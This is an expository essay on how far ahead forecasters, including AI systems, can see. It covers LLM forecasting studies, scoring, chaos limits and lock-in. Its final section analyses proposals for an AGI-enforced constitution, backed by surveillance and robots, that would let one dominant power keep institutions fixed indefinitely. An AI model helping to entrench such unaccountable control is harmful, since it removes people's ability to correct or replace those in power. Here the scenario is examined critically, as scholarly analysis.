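Merrill and colleagues also compared versions of a single model, Llama 3.1, on simulated epidemics. Forecasts 210 days ahead got worse with larger size and with the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Because all these versions came from one company, differences between companies can't be the only reason more capable models forecast worse.

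These language models worked without search, and most used very little reasoning in the tests on bare numbers. A full forecasting system might look up how similar episodes ended. More reasoning alone may not be enough, though. Letting three of the most capable models reason at length about measles barely changed their long-range errors.

### Why yes-or-no questions hide the failure

More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv worlds, with a correlation of +0.45. For the four quantities that often decline in the game, Merrill and colleagues also converted the models' percentiles into yes-or-no forecasts. More capable models did better when these were scored with the Brier score (a correlation of +0.50) but worse when the full range of values was scored (−0.51). The forecasts were identical, so the reversal must come from the scoring.

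Forecasts of the full range were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which is equivalent to asking whether the outcome will exceed each possible value, calculating the Brier score for each question, and adding up the scores. The total therefore includes scores for questions about values far beyond what usually happens.

An invented example shows how the two scores can disagree. A quantity has a 20% chance of growing from 100 to 1,000, and otherwise stays at 100. A cautious forecaster gives a 10% chance of growth to 1,000. A bold forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance of growth, but expects the quantity to reach 10,000 if it grows.

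| Forecaster | Brier score for "Will it exceed 500?" | Score for the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.170 | 153 |
| Bold | 0.160 | 504 |

Lower is better on both scores. The bold forecaster scores better on the yes-or-no question by getting the chance of growth right, but does more than three times worse on the full range by getting the size of that growth very wrong. A question about whether the quantity will exceed 5,000 would reveal the mistake, but people rarely ask about values so far outside the normal range.

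ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, so it could not have detected this failure. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about percentiles in autumn 2026. The size of a change matters as much as its probability to someone deciding how much grain to store or how many hospital beds to build.

### What would test decades

The longest lead time in any of these studies is four years, for hyperinflation events that were already in the past. Researchers could test longer forecasts by asking today's systems about 2031, 2036 and 2051, recording the answers and checking them when those years arrive. In the test by Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that they are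 right, since all three could have drawn on the same published evidence.

Testing current models on past events is much faster, but their training data may include the outcomes. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions of share price movements before and after the end of their training data. Measured performance was on average 147% higher in the earlier period. Web searches can also reveal outcomes, because articles can have the wrong date or describe events in hindsight. Without checks, information from after the forecast date appeared in 8.6% of 500 test tasks. Having two models check every article's date and accuracy cut this to 1.6%.

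A fair test of an existing model can therefore cover only the period since its training data ended. For GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, that period was about three years by October 2026. It is shortest for the newest and most capable models. A 25-year test of a model with training data up to 2026 would not finish until 2051.

Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before a past date, such as 1990, then asking it about 1995, 2000 and 2015 and scoring the answers immediately. They could let it search an archive of documents from before the same date. If they trained several such models, with data ending in 1990, 2005 and 2010, and asked them all about 2015, they would get lead times of 25, 10 and 5 years for the same questions. They could also compare each forecast with the base rate known at the time.

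If a model trained on data up to 1990 clearly beat the base rate for 2015, and researchers had ruled out leaks, this would show that some events were predictable 25 years ahead from the documents of the time. Failure would be much weaker evidence that they were unpredictable, because a stronger forecaster might have found more in the same documents. The model would probably be weaker than current ones, since there is less text from before 1990 than from before today. The amount of text would also differ between models with different end dates, so researchers would have to hold it constant to isolate the effect of lead time.

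Keeping later knowledge out of the model would be difficult. A new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction, and the people who train the model to answer questions know what happened after 1990. The choice of questions can also reveal what happened. Someone who asks a model with knowledge only up to 1990 whether the Soviet Union will break up is probably asking because it did. A fixed rule, such as asking the same question about every country, would prevent this. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it predicts 1990 to 2015 well will have fitted it to that period, so they would need to set aside other outcomes for a final test.

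Even a perfect test of this kind could draw on only one history. The years from 1900 to 2025 contain only five separate 25-year periods, and a single world war or financial crisis can affect hundreds of questions at once. Thousands of questions about those periods would therefore provide only a handful of independent tests of whether anyone can foresee the largest shocks.

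## How far ahead a superhuman forecaster could see

No one will be able to check today's AI systems on 25-year forecasts until the 2050s, but information theory already sets a limit on every forecaster, however intelligent. If the future depends on the past only through the present state of the world, then the information today's state gives about later states shrinks or stays the same as those states get more distant. This is called the data-processing inequality.

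### Why information about the future fades

Today can affect the year after next only through its effects on next year. If some feature of today's world leaves no trace in next year's, it can't help anyone predict what comes later. In the same way, a photocopy of a photocopy can't show any detail of the original that the first copy lost.

Take an invented country where two parties compete for power and the government changes hands with a probability of 5% each year. Nothing else about the country helps to predict the change. The chance that today's governing party will be in office after t years is

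½ + ½ · 0.9ᵗ.

The next table compares this country with a more stable one, where the yearly chance of a change is 0.5% and 0.99 replaces 0.9 in the formula. In both countries each party governs half the time in the long run, so the base rate is 50%. "Error removed" is how much the best possible forecaster reduces the Brier score compared with always forecasting 50%.

| Years ahead | Same party in office (5% a year) | Error removed | Same party in office (0.5% a year) | Error removed |
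|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 5 | 80% | 35% | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 67% | 12% | 95% | 82% |
| 25 | 54% | 0.5% | 89% | 61% |
| 50 | 50% | Almost none | 80% | 37% |

No amount of intelligence could improve on these figures, because the forecaster already knows everything relevant about the present. But the inequality doesn't determine how fast the information fades. After 25 years, the best forecaster has almost no skill left in one country and plenty in the other, and the inequality is consistent with both results. We also can't infer from it how close human forecasters are to the limit.

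The theorem holds only if the "state" includes everything that affects the future, such as the loyalties of army officers and the viruses circulating in bats. Forecasters see only a small part of this state, so old records can still help them by providing clues to parts of the present that they can't observe directly.

Fading information also doesn't always make forecasts less accurate. Anyone can predict that a swinging double pendulum will end up hanging still, because that outcome doesn't depend on how it is swinging now. The inequality guarantees only that, for a given event, a later state of the world contains at least as much relevant information as an earlier one.

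### The dispute over the ceiling

People disagree about whether humans are already close to the limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they are, at least in geopolitics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI dominates games like chess because of human limitations, notably speed, that matter little in most real-world tasks. In many of those tasks, they argue, chance makes the unavoidable error high, and human error is already close to that level. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

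Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. This makes their prediction hard to test. If an AI system beat the best human teams only because it was more consistent and better calibrated, they could reasonably say it had found nothing that humans had missed.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It points out that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, in 2010 individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without special tools. Each choice would have been too low. This is a good reason to doubt claims that the current leader can't be beaten. But the record would look the same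 if the improvements were shrinking toward a nearby limit, and the group concedes that the remaining room for improvement "may not be very much".

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 comparison of markets and simple models, expects AI forecasters to become slightly superhuman over the next couple of years but no more than that. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game in which even a superintelligence would have no advantage because it involves no skill. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things.

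Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond top humans. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he estimates how good they might get on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He puts Samotsvety, a highly successful forecasting team, at 40 to 50. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how much the best possible AI could improve on the best humans. For each guess, he also considers events that a prediction market prices at 50% and that later happen, and estimates the average probability such an AI would give them.

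| Alexander's assumption about AI's advantage over the best humans | Highest AI score | Average probability for an event that happens |
|---|---|---|
| As large as prediction markets' advantage over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| As large as Samotsvety's advantage over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the best possible chess player's advantage over top humans | 85 | 62% |

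For the chess anchor, he notes that computers can now beat top players despite a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. That is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore assumes the best possible forecaster is ahead of top humans by three times the gap between Samotsvety and professional superforecasters.

To average 54% on the events that happen when the market gives 50%, the AI would have to make individual forecasts that differ from the market's by much more than four percentage points. Suppose half of the events priced at 50% happen and the AI is well calibrated. It could average 54% on the events that happen by giving 64% to half of the questions and 36% to the other half. This would remove 8% of the market's squared error. By the same reasoning, the other two anchors would remove 12% and 24%. So even under Alexander's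 most optimistic anchor, about three quarters of the error on such questions would be irreducible.

Alexander describes some of his figures as "napkin-math" and says that he relied increasingly on AI for them. They also depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The score of 50 comes from the team's own track record page, which he calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested 40. With a score of 50, the second anchor is 50 plus a 15-point advantage, or 65. With a score of 40, the advantage is only 5 points, so this anchor falls to 45 and the chess anchor to about 55. The numbers help show what different views of the ceiling would mean in practice, but they are weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

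These arguments also rest mainly on questions with short lead times. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is elections, Reeves studied forecasts about games and films a few days ahead, and Alexander's scale comes from tournament questions that mostly resolve within months. Even if very high accuracy were possible on such questions, that wouldn't guarantee accurate forecasts decades ahead, as the example of the less stable of the two invented countries shows.

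Alexander considers one long-range question, whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He suggests that someone who fully understood both AI and economics might find almost no irreducible uncertainty in it. This is possible if the answer depends mostly on technical facts that are already true. But a war or a change in the law could delay automation by years, and a forecaster couldn't predict either from today's technical facts.

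### What greater skill would buy

A superhuman forecaster would presumably make less noisy judgments than human teams and have more data, better models and more computing power. How much further ahead it could see as a result depends on whether forecast errors come from chaos, drift or shocks.

Reducing noise helps with all three, because a noisy forecaster wastes information it already has. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, averaging improved forecasts most at 25 years, so reducing noise may help most at long lead times. Once the noise is gone, a forecaster can improve only by knowing more about the world.

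#### Chaos

The range of a forecast for a chaotic system grows only logarithmically with the precision of the data. Because small errors keep doubling, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by about 20 doubling times. That would be about 20 months if small political disturbances doubled in size every month, and about 40 years if they doubled every two years. No one has measured such a doubling time for politics or shown that one exists.

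Better models remove the errors that come from wrong equations, and more computing power improves probabilities by allowing more simulations, but neither slows the growth of small errors. If politics resembles Lorenz's picture of the atmosphere, in which the smaller a motion is, the faster it contributes errors, even perfect measurement would extend forecasts by only a limited time.

A superhuman forecaster might do better by predicting a chaotic system's statistics instead of its exact path. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that the statistics are sometimes predictable even when the path is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics also change chaotically, so this wouldn't always work.

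#### Drift

In principle, the gains are much larger for drift. Someone who could explain three quarters of the variance in every future year's change could forecast four times as far ahead. But a forecaster's foresight is more likely to fade for years further ahead. Suppose an AI system can explain 75% of the variance in next year's change, 60% for the year after, 48% for the third year, and so on, losing a fifth of its remaining foresight each time. These shares add up to 0.75/0.2, or 3.75, so the system removes less than four years' worth of random variation however far ahead it looks. If a "no change" forecast is good enough for 25 years, the system's forecast is good enough for about 29, compared with 100 if it could explain 75% every year.

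Better models could help more when the main error is a misjudged trend, as in Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts from short records. A superhuman forecaster who found the true trends in many areas could make such forecasts several times further ahead, as long as those trends held.

#### Shocks

Whether better forecasters can foresee a shock depends on whether its causes are visible and how early they appear. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares volcanic eruptions, which usually have warning signs, with earthquakes, which are harder to predict because conditions inside a fault are difficult to measure and because rocks break much faster than the slow movements that strain them. Better instruments inside faults might help predict earthquakes, but more thought about the existing measurements might not.

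How far ahead an AI system can forecast depends heavily on how early the signs of a shock appear. If shocks occur at a rate of 2% a year, a system that could foresee half of them, however far off, could make forecasts with an even chance of holding for 69 years instead of 35. If the signs appear only five years before each shock, the 69 years falls to 37. The system can still issue many useful warnings over that time, but almost all of them come after it has made the original forecast.

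A superhuman forecaster could also help by judging which places are at risk, even without foreseeing any particular shock. Suppose half the countries in a group face a 1% yearly risk of upheaval and the other half face 3%. A forecaster who can't tell the two halves apart will give every country a risk of 2%, while one who can will know that a forecast has an even chance of lasting 69 years for a safer country but only 23 for a riskier one.

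The table lists the invented examples. In the chaos example, the human forecaster can see 10 years ahead and errors double every year.

| Cause of error | Human forecaster | Optimistic case for AI | More cautious case for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | 10 years | 20 years, with measurements 1,000 times more precise | 13 years, with measurements 10 times more precise |
| Drift | 25 years | 100 years, if it explains three quarters of the variance in every future year | 29 years, if its foresight fades |
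| Shocks | 35 years | 69 years, if it foresees half of them at any distance | 37 years, if it foresees half of them five years ahead |

Extrapolating from the cautious cases for drift and shocks seems more realistic. The optimistic cases require today's world to contain detailed evidence about events many decades away, but for most particular events such evidence probably runs out at much shorter horizons. Exceptions are likely where the causes are slow and already in place, as with ageing populations.

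### Chaos as a ceiling on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the idea that a superintelligence could vastly outperform humans at almost everything. They define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They point out that it might have little advantage at a task because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well. They count predictions about chaotic systems among the tasks that are too hard for anyone.

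#### The pinball calculation

Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts) works through an example in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 cm. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d.

1. The ball hits the curved disk at a slightly different place, where the surface has a slightly different angle. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
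2. The bounce doubles this to at least 2d/R, because a ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives.
3. On the way to the next disk, the two possible paths separate by at least L · 2d/R, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm, which is larger than the disk's radius, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the disk or miss it.

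If the initial error is a tenth of a millimetre, the path is predictable for about three bounces. Improving the precision a millionfold, to the size of an atom, adds only about nine more. The uncertainty principle allows a much more precise position than that for an object this heavy, although Heninger treats atomic precision as a limit of quantum mechanics. By a rough calculation, the principle would allow a forecast of a little over 20 bounces for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, but heat and vibration would spoil the forecast earlier. The exact limit hardly affects the argument, because every extra bounce requires five times the precision.

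#### Prediction and control

Good pinball players can nevertheless keep a ball in play for a very long time. Heninger explains that they avoid the chaotic parts of the board by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it. He concludes that chaos limits skill because it forces players to look for places where the world is more predictable.

In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter accepts the mathematics but says it proves nothing about skill, because an unpredictable system can still be controllable. Fast reactions, accurate predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. One of the commenter's examples is the plasma in a fusion reactor, which is extremely chaotic but can be held in place by fast control systems.

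The pinball numbers support this. Suppose someone can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and correct its path with a magnet after every third bounce. The error grows to 12.5 mm before each correction and then drops back to a tenth of a millimetre. These corrections can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, although without them nobody could predict its path for more than a few bounces.

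So the commenter is right that the 12-bounce limit doesn't cap what an intelligent player can achieve, though it still limits how far ahead an observer can predict. Control also requires the power to intervene, and someone has to keep using that power for as long as the result matters.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that if chaos made planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would also make planning impossible for humans, who plan successfully all the time. It concludes that the important question is how much regularity people have not yet found, and that there is no principled reason to assume little is left. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos rules out superintelligence, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that some particular abilities have low ceilings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly says that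 there can be plenty of room to improve on humans without knowing everything, and suggests that a capable system would make plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

#### From neurons to politics

It is much harder to show that chaos limits political forecasts. Heninger and Johnson propose the human brain as one source of this chaos. According to AI Impacts, single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, with errors typically growing substantially in less than a second. If so, even a perfect copy of a brain would soon start to behave differently from the original in some ways.

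People remain fairly predictable in other respects, because parts of the brain are not behaving chaotically and average behaviour can be stable. Heninger and Johnson say it is partly unsolved whether tiny uncertainties in the brain grow large enough to affect what people do. If they do, they would matter most when one person faces a close decision with large consequences, such as whether to order an invasion, and much less for birth rates, which average over billions of people.

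### Whether the advantage shrinks over long spans

Even if AI systems become much better than humans at short-range forecasting, their advantage may shrink with lead time. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that better information processing helps less at longer horizons. At short lead times, sophisticated forecasters beat simple rules by a wide margin. As lead time grows, everyone's error approaches that of the simple rules, until extra skill makes no difference. They cite Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, where effort helps most.

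They conclude that AI will be more useful for engineering than for setting long-term strategy. In their thought experiment, a company with a human chief executive and AI advisers competes against one run entirely by AI. They doubt the all-AI company would have much advantage.

Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests as evidence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0, compared with about 0.85 for chief executives of large firms and 0.7 for members of parliament. Barak and Edelman classify politics and business leadership as the jobs with longer horizons. They argue that if raw information processing were the key to doing these jobs well, the people in them would score in the top 0.1%.

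This evidence is weak. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* points out that selecting people for several qualities lowers the average for each one. If companies chose the most suitable person in every thousand, and test scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with suitability, the people they chose would score about 0.84 standard deviations above average, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large firms. Much higher scores could still make someone a considerably better chief executive. The data also compare occupations and contain no forecasts.

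AI Impacts accepts the part of the theoretical argument that says extra intelligence helps less when a system is chaotic. But it rejects the idea that matching the best possible long-range forecast takes less skill, because finding the best simple rules is difficult. It also points out that the gap between AI and humans can be smaller without being close to zero.

In the same LessWrong discussion, Vanessa Kosoy objects that economic growth and technology have not settled around a fixed average, so there is still room for long-range planning. Barak replies that simple rules will capture most of whatever is predictable about such trends, and that the rest is noise over the long run. Simple trend forecasts have worked well for technology costs, which supports him, but nobody can use them to predict when a trend will break. A forecaster who could recognize the causes of a break decades in advance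 would beat the simple rule by a wide margin.

#### The kind of evidence matters

Whether the advantage shrinks depends on what the better forecaster knows. The next table shows, for an invented example, the share of base-rate error that each forecaster removes. The human relies on evidence that loses 30% of its value each year. One AI system uses the same evidence twice as well. The other uses it as well as the human does, but also finds evidence that loses only 3% of its value each year, such as slow changes in education or the age structure.

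| Years ahead | Human | AI that uses the same evidence better | AI that also finds slow evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| 5 | 8% | 17% | 26% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 16% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Barak and Edelman's argument fits the first AI system well, since that system's advantage over the human falls from 35 percentage points at one year to almost nothing at 10. The second system's advantage falls only from 19 points to 15 over the same period.

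Tetlock and colleagues' long-range forecasts give some evidence that advantages can last. On nuclear proliferation, experts beat non-experts by 0.01 Brier points at 5 years, when there was little room for a gap, and by 0.03 at both 10 and 25 years. Expertise was clearly useful at 25 years, on a subject where the relevant evidence changes slowly. On borders, experts had no advantage at any lead time. Merrill and colleagues' evidence is less favourable to AI, but it may be possible to correct the more capable models' tendency to extend explosive growth too far.

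### A rough figure for border changes

In the border forecasts, the average human removed about a third of the base-rate error 5 years ahead and about 12% of it 25 years ahead. If skill falls by a constant percentage each year, it halves about every 13 years, based on these figures. An AI system with twice the human skill at every lead time would be as accurate at 38 years as the average human was at 25.

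The same data give a rough maximum for how far ahead a forecaster could see. A perfect forecaster would remove all of the error at 5 years, three times as much as the humans did. If its skill then declined at the human rate, it would match the humans' 25-year performance about 46 years ahead, a gain of only about two decades.

This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, which contain nine border changes and stop at 25 years. The published scores are so coarsely rounded that the halving time could be anywhere from about 8 to 21 years, which would put the maximum between 38 and 58 years. The assumption about the rate of decline is even less certain. If human forecasters overlooked slow causes of secession, a superhuman forecaster's skill would fall more slowly than theirs and the maximum would be higher. If most secessions depend on chance events only a few years beforehand, no forecaster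 could be nearly perfect even 5 years ahead.

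## What an AI-run order could and could not foresee

Even a superhuman forecaster might foresee border changes only a few decades ahead, which is a small part of a 500-year plan. Some people who study AI still think it could keep institutions stable for thousands or even millions of years. They could be right even if long-range forecasting stays poor, because most of their argument doesn't depend on forecasting that far ahead.

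### How AI could hold institutions in place

The argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarizes and extends it. Suppose a single government, company or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. It wants a constitution to last indefinitely, and takes four steps:

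1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI the power to enforce it, for example by building all police and military robots to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

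MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

None of these steps requires a forecast. Copies in distant places protect the AGI against a flood or a bomb whenever it happens. Foresight matters more for the other things that have disrupted past regimes, and MacAskill has an answer to each.

| Source of disruption | MacAskill's answer | Does it need long-range forecasts? |
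|---|---|---|
| Successors with different values | AIs with fixed goals, rulers who never die, or descendants designed to agree | No |
| Rebellion | Surveillance, or citizens designed to support the regime | No |
| Foreign rivals | One dominant power, or technology that favours defence | No |
| New inventions | "Technological maturity", when nothing important is left to invent | Not after that point, but probably before it |
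| Disease, floods and droughts | Prediction and management | Partly |
| Leaders' own mistakes | AI forecasts of what their decisions will lead to | Yes |

MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast over longer periods than people can, which would make rulers much less likely to lose power by mistake. He also thinks that society could predict and manage almost any environmental risk. He doesn't say how many years ahead AI could forecast, and cites no evidence about forecasting. It is more plausible that society could manage environmental risks than that it could predict them, since a state with full granaries can survive a drought that nobody predicted.

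New inventions are a bigger problem. MacAskill expects AGI to bring many new technologies within years or decades. An order founded during that period would need foresight most then, but forecasting would also be hardest. If a century's worth of inventions arrived in ten years, a ten-year forecast would have to anticipate as much technical change as a 100-year forecast normally does.

MacAskill also argues that rulers could secure the distant future in stages. A world government that will very probably hold power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages add up to 10,230 years. With a 90% chance of success at each stage, the chance of completing all ten is 35%. Even keeping the chance at 90% requires the yearly risk of losing power to halve from each stage to the next,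 because each stage lasts twice as long. To have a good chance of lasting forever, the rulers would have to reduce the risk faster. If the chance of failure was 10% in the first stage and halved with every later one, the order would have about an 81% chance of never falling. In his essay, MacAskill describes how the risk could fall but doesn't estimate how fast.

"Forever" may be the wrong standard. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that even a power that dominated the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

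### A steady rate of disruption

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how the effects of present actions fade. Longtermism is the view that we should choose mainly by the effects of our actions on the far future. Tarsney imagines someone who tries to put the world into a better state, hoping that it will stay there when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Later events that Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the difference.

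Such events can cancel the effects of founding a political order. A war might destroy the order, or, if the founders had failed, other people might have built the same institutions later. After either event, it no longer matters whether the founders succeeded. If these events arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the founding still makes a difference after t years is exp(−rt), the same formula as for forecasts that shocks can void.

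Tarsney requires only that the events counted in r be independent of the choice, as far as the person choosing can tell, so r can include foreseeable events. A war that everyone saw coming counts if nobody prevented it. Better forecasts therefore lower r only if someone can act on them. Other measures, such as spreading the population over more places, can lower r without any forecasts.

Small differences in r have large effects over long periods. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would add 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent human extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately pessimistic figure. If humanity then stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion healthy years of life each year, the expected gain each year is 0.00012 healthy years, for as long as the difference lasts. The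 total is roughly 0.00012/r, which exceeds the 10,000 years from public health only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year.

If humanity settles other stars, this threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000. If it stays on Earth, Tarsney's more generous figures for the other quantities give a threshold of 0.6% a year, 500,000 times higher than in the pessimistic case. He reports results for a wide range of values of r rather than trying to choose one.

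He suspects that r is higher for institutions and values than for extinction, since people can undo a reform or achieve it later if it fails the first time. MacAskill in effect argues that r for institutions could fall almost to zero once AI enforces them. No one can tell which of them is closer to the truth, because no AI-enforced constitution has existed.

Tarsney adds that if we don't know r, our estimate of it should fall as time passes without a nullifying event. Suppose a new order is equally likely to be fragile, with a 2% yearly risk of collapse, or sturdy, with a 0.1% risk. If it is still standing after 100 years, the chance that it is sturdy has risen from 50% to 87%, and the expected risk has fallen from 1.05% a year to 0.35%. The order's founders can't wait for this evidence. It may reassure later rulers, but they would still face a 13% chance that the order is fragile and has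 been lucky.

### What planners would want to know

Planners might ask whether a particular province will secede in 2071, how many provinces secede in a typical century, or whether anyone is organizing a secession now. Answering these questions requires very different kinds of knowledge. The table shows how well the evidence supports answers to the first two.

| Years ahead | Which event will happen, and when | How often such events happen |
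|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best forecasters do much better than chance on many political questions, but nobody predicts economic growth well | Good where records are long and conditions stable |
| 10 | Experts beat the base rate on nuclear proliferation and borders, and nobody has tested AI systems | Usable if the causes stay the same |
| 25 | Experts roughly halve the base rate's error on proliferation, but have little skill on borders | Usable if the causes stay the same, which is less likely |
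| 100 | No scored forecasts | Extrapolation only |

The scored forecasts of political events extend at most 25 years ahead, and the United Nations' 1958 population projection extended about 40. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead. Anything in the bottom row is therefore a guess about whether patterns from much shorter periods will continue.

Planners can often estimate how frequent an event is even when they can't predict individual cases. Records of 200 countries over 50 years contain 10,000 country-years. If they include 100 revolutions, the rate is about 1% per country per year, give or take 0.2 percentage points if the revolutions are independent. That is precise enough to decide how much a federation of many countries should spend preparing for revolutions.

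The risk of events that strike the whole order at once is harder to estimate, because a world state with one AI system gains only one year of experience per year. It would need 300 years without a system-wide failure to be 95% sure that the yearly risk of one was below 1%. Records from older states would be a poor substitute because none of them relied on AI.

The table omits knowledge of the present because it has no lead time. That knowledge can be surprisingly poor, as demographers' errors about current populations show. AI systems that read millions of documents and sensor readings a day could probably improve it a great deal, but some things would be much harder to observe, such as whether army officers who profess loyalty mean it. Monitoring also has to continue for as long as the order lasts, whereas a forecast can be written once.

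### Warning time and response time

A forecast helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose the first signs of a new crop disease appear three years before it ruins the harvest, and replacing all the vulnerable crops takes ten years. Doing nothing would lead to 100 units of damage, and each tenth of the replacement finished in time prevents 10.

| Situation | Work finished in time | Loss |
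|---|---|---|
| Three years' warning, ten years' work | 30% | 70 |
| The same, but planners learn the exact date as soon as the signs appear | 30% | 70 |
| Warning comes five years ahead | 50% | 50 |
| Farmers can replace the crops in five years | 60% | 40 |
| Farmers have done 70% of the work before any warning | 100% | 0 |

Planners should start at once and work as fast as they can whether or not they know the exact date, so learning it has no value here. They would benefit more from an earlier warning, a faster response, or work done in advance.

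To decide how much to spend on the reserve, planners need to know how often such diseases strike, but not when the next one will come. If they strike in 2% of years, an order without the reserve loses an average of 1.4 units a year, so the reserve is worth up to that much to planners who care only about average losses. If they strike in 0.5% of years, it is worth up to 0.35 units a year. Planners also need monitoring to know when to start the remaining work.

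Even a vague forecast made ten years ahead can be valuable, sometimes more so than a near-perfect one made three years ahead. Suppose that the full ten years of work costs 10 units and prevents the whole loss of 100. The work is then worth starting wherever the chance of the disease is above 10%. A forecaster who could tell, ten years ahead, which regions face a 20% chance and which face a 5% chance would show planners where to begin. The disease would never arrive in four fifths of the flagged regions, but preparing in all of them would still be worth the cost.

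An AI-run order might gain more from faster responses than from better forecasts. Barak and Edelman's argument that AI will be more useful for engineering than for long-term strategy supports this. If AI systems cut the time to design a vaccine or a new crop from years to weeks, a short warning would be enough to deal with many more dangers. But some parts of a response are hard to speed up. Wheat still needs a season to grow, and a country that runs short of young adults can't raise more in less than about 20 years.

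### Lasting without long foresight

An AI-run order could in principle last for a very long time while seeing only a few years ahead, much as a pinball player can keep a ball in play without knowing its path. It would watch for trouble, correct small problems before they grow, and keep reserves for the problems it misses. It would not need to know what will happen in 200 years, as long as it could still do these things then.

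MacAskill, making a different point, cites the American founders, who wrote liberal values into their constitution. By his count, those values have lasted more than 250 years in a modified but recognizable form. The founders did not foresee railways or nuclear weapons, but they included a procedure for amendments. A single success proves little, since many other constitutions failed and we pay more attention to the one that lasted.

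Tarsney suggests that good institutions might persist if their constitutions could resist temporary bad leaders but were flexible enough to adapt to new circumstances. He thinks people may not understand societies well enough to get this balance right. The four steps for an AGI-enforced constitution do much more to resist change than to allow it. Rules that nobody can alter are dangerous if the forecasts behind them are wrong. The founders could instead lock in a procedure for revising the rules, and MacAskill allows for values that contain a recipe for their own change. That would make the order more adaptable but reduce the certainty that makes lock-in attractive to rulers.

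Even with reserves, planners need some foresight to decide what to store and what to watch. Grain is useful in a drought, a war or a volcanic winter, while a vaccine usually works against one disease. According to Tarsney, the existential risks that most worry people today were mostly unimaginable even 100 years ago, and arose as unforeseen consequences of growing technological and industrial power. Planners in 1926 would have had no reason to monitor uranium enrichment, because scientists had not yet discovered nuclear fission.

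Dangers that nobody has thought of can limit how long even a well-prepared order lasts. Suppose an order faces fatal shocks at a rate of 2% a year, foresees three quarters of them, and prepares for those perfectly. The rate falls to 0.5%, and the order has an even chance of surviving 139 years instead of 35. Stockpiling more against the dangers it foresaw would not help. Spare factories, savings and widely spread settlements would help against many of the dangers it did not foresee, though probably not all.

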